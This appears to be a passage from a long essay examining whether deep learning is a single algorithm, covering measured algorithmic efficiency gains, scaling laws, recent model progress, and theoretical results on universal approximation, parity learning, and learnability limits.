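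The evidence that deep learning is one algorithm and the evidence that it is a family of methods mostly concern different components of a system. The similarities appear when researchers change the architecture and keep the data and objective, as in the comparison of diffusion models. The Olmo team kept the architecture and changed the data and objective, and the model's abilities moved in several directions. Architectures still differ in how efficiently they learn, which is separate from what they eventually learn. But on this evidence, a designer can swap architectures more freely than objectives or datasets.

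### Exact procedure, template or field

Deep learning is not one algorithm if "algorithm" means an exact procedure. Systems differ in their inputs, their objectives and the models they return, and these differences are more than borderline cases such as a little extra momentum. Even a single product can require several procedures in sequence. Olmo 3's developers trained it with at least three different objectives and averaged weights between some of the stages.

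The claim that deep learning is one algorithm is much stronger if it refers to a template. All four systems adjust their weights by the same loop of prediction, loss, backpropagation and update, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Deep learning can reasonably count as one algorithm for images, games and text in the same sense that quicksort is one algorithm for sorting numbers and names. But this loop describes only how the weights change. It leaves out AlphaZero's search, the verifiers that score a language model's answers and the choice of data, each of which greatly affected what the finished system could do.

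As a field, deep learning is a fairly loose family of methods. It includes networks from the 1960s that learned by solving equations and a learning rule that another network discovered in 2025. The theory that Simon and colleagues hope for might cover most of the methods that learn by gradients. It would help researchers predict which combinations are likely to work, but they would still have to decide what the system should learn and find a training signal for it.

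## How much changes of algorithm have mattered

Altman's essay implies that recent progress happened because researchers had already found the algorithm and companies ran it on more and more computers. The alternative is that researchers kept replacing parts of the algorithm, and that the old version would have done much worse on the same machines. One way to choose between these explanations is to train old and new methods side by side and measure how much computation each needs.

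Researchers usually report the result as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance. Suppose an old method needs 10^21 arithmetic operations to reach a certain loss on unseen text, and a new method reaches the same loss with 10^20. The new method then has a gain of 10. In general, if the old method uses C operations, the new one needs:

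C / f(C)

Here f(C) is the gain, which is a function of C because it can depend on scale. A method that saves half the computation in a small training run might save 99% in a large one.

This literature uses the word "algorithm" broadly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use it for everything except the amount of computation, including the architecture, the optimiser and the balance between model size and data.

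### The 22,000-fold estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of language models. It estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months. Progress in image recognition was apparently slower. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years.

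Over roughly the same decade, developers increased the computation used to train language models about ten-million-fold. That is seven powers of ten, compared with a little over four for the 22,000-fold estimate of algorithmic progress. Even on this high estimate, added computation contributed more than better algorithms. But this comparison assumes that the methods of 2012 would have used the extra computation as well as later methods did.

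Historical records can also mislead, because larger training runs tended to use better methods, which makes the effects of scale and method hard to separate. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a 2025 analysis by Whitfill suggests that correcting for this could shrink the estimate by about a factor of ten. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments instead of relying on historical records.

### Replacing one component at a time

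The researchers first ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system to measure its contribution. They started from a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much computation each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, predicting the next token is about as uncertain as guessing among 200 equally likely tokens.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
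|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| A newer non-linear function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and their combined gain was smaller than the separate gains in the table would imply. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that was a standard choice for language before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains from every improvement between the two gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. They also built an early-style transformer by reverting four components at once. Multiplying the separate gains gives the modern version 3.55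 times the efficiency of this one, but the measured factor was 1.33.

They explain the shortfall with a comparison to cars. A Ford Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't fit it. Swapping engines to measure a century of progress would therefore overstate how much the modern engine contributed. The same is true of optimisers. Adam helps transformers, but the people who built the best LSTMs mostly preferred plain stochastic gradient descent or another alternative. Goodfellow and colleagues were therefore right to call the parts of the recipe only "mostly" independent.

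The experiments left out some improvements that are hard to test in small models. Gundlach and colleagues used other studies to estimate a gain of about a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. They estimated a factor of about 3 from better datasets and about 1.6 from better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying these three gains by 7.9 gives a total of about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

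### Gains that grow with scale

The explanation they propose for most of the gap is that some improvements are worth more in larger training runs. To test it, they trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text. To each family they fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts the loss from the amount of computation:

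L = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

The constant 1.9 is the irreducible loss, an estimate of how unpredictable the text would be even for a perfect model. A is another constant. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as computation grows, and was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

This small difference compounds as computation increases. Ten times as much computation removes about 19% of the reducible loss from the transformer and about 14% from the LSTM. Halving it takes about 1,700 times as much computation for the transformer and about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grew from a factor of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to a factor of 29 at a loss of 4.4. Based on the fitted curves, it was about 77 for the amounts of computation common in 2017.

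Most of the other changes had no such effect. The early-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, and switching between AdamW and stochastic gradient descent barely changed the exponent. These improvements save about the same fraction of compute at every scale.

The second improvement that grew with scale was a change in how developers divided computation between model size and training data, not a change in architecture. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published influential advice on this division. With ten times the computation, a developer following it would make the model about 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, and trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly. Later researchers traced the error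 in the earlier advice partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had used. Following that advice is only slightly inefficient at the scales the team tested, but increasingly inefficient at larger ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and reconstructed a total gain of 3,360.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the logarithm |
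|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so their logarithms add, and the table shows each change's share of the total logarithm. The first two changes make up 88% of it. This is a sensible way to divide the credit, but it can make the remaining changes look less useful than they were. Without them, the total gain would fall from 3,360 to about 1,300.

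The reconstruction also blurs the distinction between better algorithms and more computation. For somebody with a budget of 10^16 operations, the total gain was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that better chips would have brought in ten years under Moore's law. The transformer brought a gain of several hundredfold only to organisations that could afford enormous training runs. Because computing budgets grew every year, the measured gain would have kept rising even in years without new algorithms.

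The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. If each mixture-of-experts transformer in a series is trained with more computation than the last, their algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain. The largest transformer run took roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, so the figure depends on extending the curves across nearly five powers of ten. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10^16 operations unchanged, the total would be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. The experiments also didn't compare datasets, and nobody knows how closely developers had followed Kaplan's advice before 2022.

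The LSTM baseline is another weak point, because it had only a single layer. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers and got worse results at every size. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and very few have done the same for LSTMs. People long thought that stochastic gradient descent was inherently bad at training transformers, until someone found settings that nearly closed the gap. Better settings might help the LSTM too. The ranking of the changes is more certain than the total gain, since the same two changes accounted for most of the gain in every sensitivity test.

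### Architectures that perform alike

Earlier work had suggested that the architecture hardly affects the exponent. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained networks of many sizes for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Better models had lower errors, but their errors fell with more data at about the same rate. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found something similar for translation.

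Similarly, convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well at image recognition. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images. After further training on a standard benchmark, the networks matched the published results of vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. Convolutional networks had apparently fallen behind partly because nobody had trained them on the same scale.

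Language models now have serious alternatives to the pure transformer. One is the state-space model, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of using attention to look back at every earlier token. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained models of both kinds with 8 billion parameters on the same data. The state-space models did as well as the transformers or better on many tasks, but were worse at copying from their input and at learning from examples in it. A hybrid with attention in 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average.

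Even the LSTM, once redesigned, has compared favourably with transformers. Beck and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, studied a version with up to 7 billion parameters and found that its advantage grew with the length of the text. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately excluded such later variants because they wanted a baseline that was available in 2012.

These results are compatible with a large gain from the transformer. The architectures that perform alike are mostly modern designs, whose developers have had years to borrow ideas from one another, while the LSTM in the MIT experiments was an old design. In speech recognition, too, Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. The xLSTM result suggests that the old LSTM's particular design held it back, rather than the fact that it read text one token at a time. Choosing one good architecture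 over another probably makes little difference today, but the choice mattered a great deal in 2017.

### Progress since 2023

The MIT study stops at 2023 and covers only pretraining. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured later progress from test scores. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then assumed that:

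capability = k · log(computation) + b

The number b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data, and k measures how much capability rises with the logarithm of computation. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because the models in a generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the logarithm of computation could fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year without any loss of capability. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the computation needed for a given capability fell roughly sixfold each year.

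On the same central estimate, a developer with a constant budget would have gained about 0.3 units of capability a year. Leading models improved by 0.55 a year, which is about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better algorithms and data would account for slightly more than half of that progress. But the three Llama generations gave very different values of k, and the annual gain could be anywhere from a factor of 1, meaning no progress, to a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues also assumed that the gain is the same at every scale. They didn't have enough data to check this, and the MIT experiments contradict it.

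GPT-5's performance is hard to explain by computation alone. It scored much higher than GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI, the research group behind much of this work, estimated that OpenAI used less computation to pretrain it. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article on the news site Transformer, reported this estimate and gave two reasons for the smaller run: OpenAI was short of chips, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. These were mainly the later training stages, especially reinforcement learning.

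Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless thinks that models get most of their intelligence from one process, training to predict a very large body of data. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he concedes that developers use a variety of methods, but writes that these are "mostly harnessing the intelligence" that comes from this training. He supports this with the company's own figures for pretraining loss on a fixed set of text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. When it reached about 0.76, the resulting model began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another.

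This is a good argument that prediction is the foundation of a language model's abilities, but a weaker one for a fixed algorithm, because researchers can lower the loss with better methods as well as more computation. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing.

The loss also misses a good deal of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. He mentions a suspicion that the lack of change is an artefact of the measurement, but doubts it.

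Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling advice and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar point in December 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists his figures. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Some of the rise from GPT-4o to o3 may come from more computation spent on reinforcement learning rather than from greater efficiency, but pretraining the same kind of network for longer would not have produced that rise.

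Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The publication Transformer had calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for pretraining alone if OpenAI had kept to its earlier rate of growth. Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there pointed out that "most" could leave out the company's largest models.

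Kaplan's 2020 paper did a lot to persuade the industry that more computation reliably makes models better, but he now gives algorithms the larger role. He still describes computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

### What a fixed algorithm would have achieved

If "one algorithm" means an exact procedure, one fixed algorithm plus more computing power does not explain the progress. Altman's statement that results get better with more computation is true of each procedure separately. A company that had kept the LSTM of 2012 would have seen its models improve as it bought more computers, and could have predicted by how much. But its models would have improved more slowly than its competitors' models, so it would have fallen further behind with every increase in budget.

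The comparison is much more favorable to the template. In the main MIT experiment, the LSTM and the transformer used the same training text, objective and optimizer (AdamW), and differed only in architecture. The largest gain in the reconstruction therefore came from changing one slot, with the training loop unchanged. The template also remained in use through the recent shift to reinforcement learning. Someone who calls deep learning one algorithm in this sense can accept every measurement here, as long as they don't also claim that the contents of the slots are unimportant.

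For the field as a whole, two changes account for most of the reconstructed gain up to 2023, and one of them corrected a mistake about how to allocate computation. If deep learning were a large family of equally important techniques, the gain should have been spread across many of them. Progress that depends on a few rare discoveries is hard to extrapolate. It is also hard to spot early, because a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small test, or even worse than the method it should replace. Researchers may therefore need a great deal of computation just to find the next such method.

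## What deep networks can represent and what training can find

Altman also claimed that deep learning can learn any distribution of data. For that to be true, some setting of a network's parameters has to compute the right function, and training has to find that setting, or one almost as good, with a reasonable amount of time and data. Mathematicians have known since 1989 that suitable settings exist for a very wide range of functions. It is harder to determine whether training will find them, and sometimes it does not.

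People often confuse what a model can represent with what it can learn. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts well-known objections to language models and finds that a surprising number are about what a model can learn, even when they sound like claims about what it can represent. An n-gram model, by contrast, has a genuine limit on what it can represent. Because it predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, it cannot add two integers of arbitrary length, however much text it has been fitted to. Deep networks have few limits of this kind.

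### Universal approximation

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Take a continuous function f on a bounded region, such as all inputs between 0 and 1, and choose a tolerance ε, however small. Then there are a number of hidden units N and a set of weights for which

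|f(x) − Σ v_i σ(w_i · x + b_i)| < ε

for every x in the region. The sum runs over the N hidden units, and σ is a fixed S-shaped function. Later proofs extended the result to almost every non-linear function, including the ReLU.

With one input and ReLUs, the idea is easy to see. Each hidden unit adds one bend to a line, and a line with enough bends can follow any curve. For x² between 0 and 1, two units already give a rough fit:

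½ · max(0, x) + max(0, x − ½)

This broken line meets x² at 0, ½ and 1, and differs from it by at most 1/16 between those points. Ten evenly spaced bends reduce the largest error to 1/400, and a hundred reduce it to 1/40,000.

The theorem guarantees that some finite N is enough, but N can be enormous. A grid with ten points per input has 100 points for two inputs and 10^50 for fifty, although much smaller networks suffice for functions with a helpful structure. The theorem also doesn't cover learning from data. The weights above come from knowing that the function is x², whereas a learner has only examples. The theorem doesn't show how to find the weights, whether by gradient descent or any other method. It also guarantees nothing outside the chosen region. At x = 2, the broken line gives 2.5 instead of 4.

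Polynomials are also universal approximators, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, but nobody takes this as evidence that fitting polynomials will lead to general intelligence. Universal approximation rules out one reason deep learning might fail, but it can't explain why deep networks succeed where older methods did not.

A related result does limit how large the network needs to be. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) recall that if a computer can compute a yes-or-no function in T steps, a network of size roughly T² can express it. Any function with a reasonably fast program can therefore be expressed by a reasonably small network. The number of examples needed to determine the weights also grows only moderately with the size of the network.

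Finding the weights is the difficult part. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. An algorithm that takes 2^n steps is not efficient, because 2^n grows faster than any fixed power. For n = 50, n³ is 125,000, while 2^n is about 10^15. Finding the weights that best fit a dataset is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for it would also yield efficient methods for a huge class of other problems that have no known efficient method. Practitioners use gradient descent anyway, and it often works.

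### Transformers that write out their steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it produces the next token. If standard conjectures are right, no fixed transformer can give the final order of five cups after an arbitrarily long series of swaps without writing anything down in between. It can if it writes down the order after each swap and reads it back, because feeding the output back into the network in effect makes the network deeper. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, cite a 2023 proof by Feng and colleagues that the same holds for basic arithmetic problems.

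With enough written steps, a transformer can simulate general computation. The usual proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape according to a finite table of rules. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine: the symbol it wrote, the direction it moved and its new internal state. To produce the next token, the transformer adds up the past movements to find the current position on the tape. It then uses attention to look up the last symbol written there, and its other layers apply the matching rule. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2024 that idealised transformers with a polynomial number of written steps can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

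Real models have a limited context and limited numerical precision, so they can carry out only computations that fit within those limits. The proof also relies on weights set by hand, so it shows that a transformer could run any program, but not that training would produce the right program.

### Parity, a function with almost no gradient

Parity functions give an unusually clear example of the difference between what a network can represent and what training can find. Suppose each input is 50 random bits. Someone secretly chooses some of the positions, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to work out which positions were chosen from labelled examples. Each position is either chosen or not, so there are 2^50, or about 10^15, possible parity functions.

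A small network can represent any of them. The "exclusive or" problem is the case with two bits, and the solution extends easily. If s is the number of chosen bits that are 1, the network can compute:

max(0, s) − 2 · max(0, s − 1) + 2 · max(0, s − 2) − …

As s goes up from 0, the result alternates between 0 and 1. Fifty hidden units are enough.

The function is also easy to learn with a method from school algebra. Let c_i be 1 if position i is in the secret set and 0 if it isn't. Every example then gives an equation for the unknown c's, in which only odd and even matter:

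c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2 + … + c_50 x_50 = y (mod 2)

In a version with three bits, the examples 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 111 → 0 give the equations c_1 + c_2 = 1, c_2 + c_3 = 1 and c_1 + c_2 + c_3 = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the third leaves c_3 = 1, so c_2 = 0 and c_1 = 1, which means the secret positions are the first and the third. Gaussian elimination does this systematically for any number of unknowns. With 50 bits, 50 random examples determine the answer about 29% of the time, because some equations may repeat information from others, and 60 examples determine it about 99.9% of the time. The work grows roughly with n³, so a laptop needs only a fraction of a second.

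Gradient descent struggles to learn parity functions because any two different ones agree on exactly half of all inputs. They agree whenever the positions that belong to only one of the two secret sets contain an even number of 1s, which happens half the time. A guess that gets 49 of the 50 positions right is therefore no more accurate than a coin flip, so accuracy gives a learner that improves by small steps no indication of which step to take.

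The gradient shows the same thing. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let p(x) be the correct label and f(x) the network's output. For the loss ½(p(x) − f(x))², averaged over all inputs, the gradient is:

average of f(x)∇f(x) − average of p(x)∇f(x)

Here ∇f(x) is the rate at which the output changes with each parameter. Only the second term depends on which parity function is the right one. Kim and Suzuki use a 2017 result by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which limits how much the gradient can vary from one candidate function to another:

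variance of the gradient ≤ G² / number of candidates

G² is the average squared length of ∇f(x). Parity functions are uncorrelated with one another, like directions at right angles, so ∇f cannot have large components along all 10^15 of them at once. If G is 1, the gradients for two candidates typically differ by about 3 × 10^−8, which is close to the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A random batch of B examples adds a sampling error of about 1/√B. Reducing that error to 3 × 10^−8 would take around 10^15 examples, roughly the number of possible inputs.

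Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, tested this by colouring each square of a 13 × 13 grid black or white at random and labelling the picture by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units fitted 1,000 training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination would almost certainly have found the rule from about 180 pictures. One small network is limited evidence, but the calculation above gives good reason to expect larger ones to fail in the same way.

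### Gradient descent as an imitator

Abbe and Sandon proved that gradient descent can learn parity if the designer carefully chooses the network and its starting weights. The designer has to choose them without knowing the secret set, since a designer who knew it could build the answer into the network.

1. Choose any efficient learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. A network of moderate size can perform its calculations, because they consist of simple operations.
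2. Set aside some of the network's weights as memory, so that their values record what the algorithm needs to remember.
3. Connect the rest so that a gradient step leaves the calculating parts alone and changes the memory weights exactly as the algorithm requires. Stochastic gradient descent, given one example at a time, then writes the algorithm's notes into the network.
4. After the last example, the network uses its memory to make the predictions that the algorithm would have made.

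A correct prediction produces no error and so no update. The network would therefore learn only from examples it got wrong, which are not a fair sample. Abbe and Sandon add random bits to the examples to get around this.

Abbe and Sandon prove that if some algorithm can learn a class of functions in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples, then stochastic gradient descent on a suitable network can learn it almost as accurately, even if the gradients contain small errors. They conclude that deep learning is "a universal learning paradigm".

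Their negative theorem concerns gradient descent on large batches. It uses a quantity called cross-predictability, which measures how well one function from a class predicts another:

CP = average over pairs F, F′ of (average over x of F(x) · F′(x))²

The labels are again +1 and −1. If all the functions in the class are the same, CP is 1. For parity functions of 50 bits it is 2^−50, because two randomly chosen functions are uncorrelated unless they happen to be identical. For training with batches of m examples and random noise of size σ in each update, Abbe and Sandon prove that:

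accuracy ≤ ½ + (J / σ) · (1/m + CP)^(1/4)

J is the total size of the steps that training would take on random labels. If CP is tiny and the batches are very large, accuracy stays close to ½ for any network and any starting weights. With a batch of one example, the bound is too weak to rule anything out, which is consistent with the imitation succeeding.

They prove a sharper version for parity functions. When n is large enough, gradient descent on the full average fails even with almost 2^(n/10) steps and noise with a variance as small as 2^(−n/10), under similarly generous limits on the learning rate and the gradients. That is about 10^30 steps for 1,000 bits but only 32 for 50 bits, so the theorem describes how the difficulty grows but does not settle the 50-bit case.

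The noise in this theorem is so small that Gaussian elimination would still work with the same amount of noise in the labels. Gradient descent fails because it averages over many examples. Each example gives one exact equation about the secret set, and averaging removes almost all of that information. Stochastic gradient descent can also fail, for instance with more noise in the starting weights and updates, or if each step changes only a few weights.

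Most practitioners start a network from random weights, which do not favour any input position. So if noisy gradient descent cannot learn a randomly chosen parity function from any starting point, it cannot learn a typical one from a random starting point either. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that random starting weights cause the failure even without added noise.

They expect pictures and sounds to be much easier to learn. The objects in a photograph are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network probably computes something slightly related to the colour of that pixel, and training can build on that weak correlation. This argument is informal, but it agrees with their results on simpler parity functions. If the secret set always contains three of the 50 bit positions, there are only 19,600 possible sets, and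 gradient descent can learn the function efficiently with a suitable network.

### One universal algorithm, or another one in disguise?

The positive theorem does not prove Altman's claim, even for what can be learned efficiently. In the parity example, the learning algorithm is Gaussian elimination, which the designer has put into the starting weights, and stochastic gradient descent only updates its memory. With different starting weights, the same optimiser would carry out a different learning algorithm. Deep learning is universal here in much the same way as a computer, which can run any program once somebody has written it.

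Abbe and Sandon see no obvious reason to replace a learning algorithm with a network that imitates it, so they don't recommend the construction for practical use. Their theorem matters more to anyone who wants to prove that deep learning has limits, because such a proof has to restrict the starting weights, the noise or something else about the training.

A stronger version of the theorem weakens this objection. Abbe and Sandon show that, for a fixed budget of n^c examples and n^c steps per example, one can build a single starting network that learns any class of functions learnable within that budget. The designer then doesn't need to know which algorithm the task requires. Even so, the network simulates a general-purpose learner that could run without it. The obvious way to build such a learner is to try a great many programs and keep the one that predicts best, which would be far too slow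 to be practical.

The theorem therefore supports the claim about the template, since some way of filling the slots works for every efficiently learnable class. It doesn't support the claim about an exact procedure, such as training a standard network from random weights, and parity is strong evidence against that claim. Real systems often fall between these cases, because developers adapt a pretrained network to a new task instead of starting from random weights. Pretraining might produce starting weights from which a network learns unusually well, but the theorem doesn't show whether it does, because the weights in its proof were constructed by hand.

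### Learning parity from worked steps

Kim and Suzuki changed the training data. They broke the parity of k bits into a tree of small problems, each with two inputs. Finding the parity of eight bits, for example, takes seven steps: four to combine the bits in pairs, two to combine those four results in pairs, and one to combine the last two. A one-layer transformer outputs the result of each step and uses it in later ones. The loss counts errors in all the steps, not just in the final answer.

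Suppose the inputs have d bits and training uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier results at each step. When d is large, somewhat more than d² examples and a single gradient update are enough for a small error. Each step depends on only two earlier values, and 50 bits form 1,225 pairs, compared with about 10^15 subsets, so the right pair produces a clear signal in the gradient.

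Kim and Suzuki also proved a version of the result in which the model must use its own earlier results during training. A mistake near the bottom of the tree would then corrupt the results above it, so they added a filter that blocks later steps until the earlier ones give useful output. Training solves one level of the tree at a time, so 32 secret bits require five updates.

They tested four variants on 64-bit inputs with 100,000 examples.

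| Training method | Result for 32 secret bits |
|---|---|
| Only the final answer counts | Stopped improving almost at once |
| All steps count, model uses its own results | Steps improved, final answer did not |
| All steps count, with teacher forcing | Solved |
| All steps count, with the filter | Solved |

Using several layers didn't help the model that learned only from final answers.

Much of the improvement comes from the extra information in the data. In all three variants with steps, including the one with the filter, the loss compares each step with its correct result. Whoever prepares these results has to know which bits are in the secret set, which is what the learner was supposed to discover. Kim and Suzuki also designed the transformer for the task, with attention that depends only on positions and a fixed function that turns the average of two values into their parity.

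Emmanuel Abbe, Samy Bengio and colleagues studied a wider range of tasks in a 2024 paper on how far transformers can reason. They found that giving a transformer extra space for intermediate work did not overcome this kind of barrier by itself, whereas training it on well-chosen intermediate steps could. A transformer that writes out its steps can represent almost any computation, but it still has to learn which steps to write. Human explanations are useful training data partly because people have already worked out many of these steps.

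### Data that no efficient learner can learn

Ordinary gradient descent fails to learn parity, but a different algorithm learns it easily. Cryptography provides functions that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn. A pseudorandom function quickly computes an output from each input and a short secret key. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from coin flips.

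Suppose an efficient learner studied many inputs and outputs of a pseudorandom function and then predicted new outputs, each a single bit, correctly 51% of the time. Nobody can predict real coin flips better than half the time, so the learner would be an efficient test for telling the outputs from coin flips. By definition, no such test exists for a pseudorandom function, so no efficient learner can do this, whether it uses a deep network or any other method. The argument assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Any particular candidate may also turn out to be weak.

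The function has a fast program, so a moderately sized network can represent it. A few hundred output bits are usually enough data to identify a 128-bit key in principle. But the learner would have to find that key among about 3 × 10^38 possible keys, and no efficient shortcut exists.

Taken literally, Altman's phrase "any distribution of data" is almost certainly false, and so is his remark about learning the underlying rules, because the rule that generates pseudorandom data is short and exact, yet training can't find it. Abbe and Sandon's theorem is consistent with this because it covers only functions that some efficient algorithm can learn. But pseudorandom data mostly come from machines that people built to produce them, and a learner that failed only on encrypted data would still be extraordinarily general.

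### Is human behaviour learnable?

A limit on learning from data that people care about would be more serious. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that learning to behave like a human from examples of human behaviour is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any machine learning method, including methods not yet invented.

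Each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. For every situation there is a set B_s of behaviours that people might show, out of a larger set B of possible ones. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, for which:

probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

This standard is very low. The fraction is just the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast when situations become more complex, and the method needs to succeed only some of the time.

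The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved to be intractable in 2022. The task is to determine from examples labelled 0 or 1 whether a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method, one could run it several times on these examples and test the resulting programs on new ones. A program that beat chance would show that a perfect program exists, and repeated failure would show that none does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist.

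Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that AI systems built in the next few decades will at best be "decoys" that look human in undemanding tests. They add that modelling the mind piece by piece would not avoid this, because combining the pieces efficiently would mean solving the same intractable problem.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) replies that the proof changes where the examples come from. Dr. Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from people, but in the proof they come from the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which can use any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on those examples. The proof shows only that no efficient method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s.

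Guerzhoy exposes the mistake by replacing human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. Because the proof uses no facts about people, it would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although networks have done it since 2012. It would even show that a computer cannot learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result is a lower bound, because real engineers have messier data and a harder job than Dr. Ingenia. But they made her job harder in another respect by requiring her method to work for arbitrary distributions. Language models also give some reason for doubt, because writing the next word is a human behaviour, and even the tiny transformers in the MIT experiments predicted it far better than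 chance. A few successes cannot refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with complexity, but they fit poorly with the claim that AI systems do not even approximate human behaviour.

Someone might try to repair the proof by showing that some human behaviour is unlearnable. People can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, including encryption. Guerzhoy's example is a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. Nobody could learn to predict the encrypted messages without seeing the key, but this is hardly an interesting failure to imitate people. If the data included the person's intermediate steps, the learning problem might become much easier, as it did for parity. It is also unclear whether people carry out procedures that differ much from known ones.

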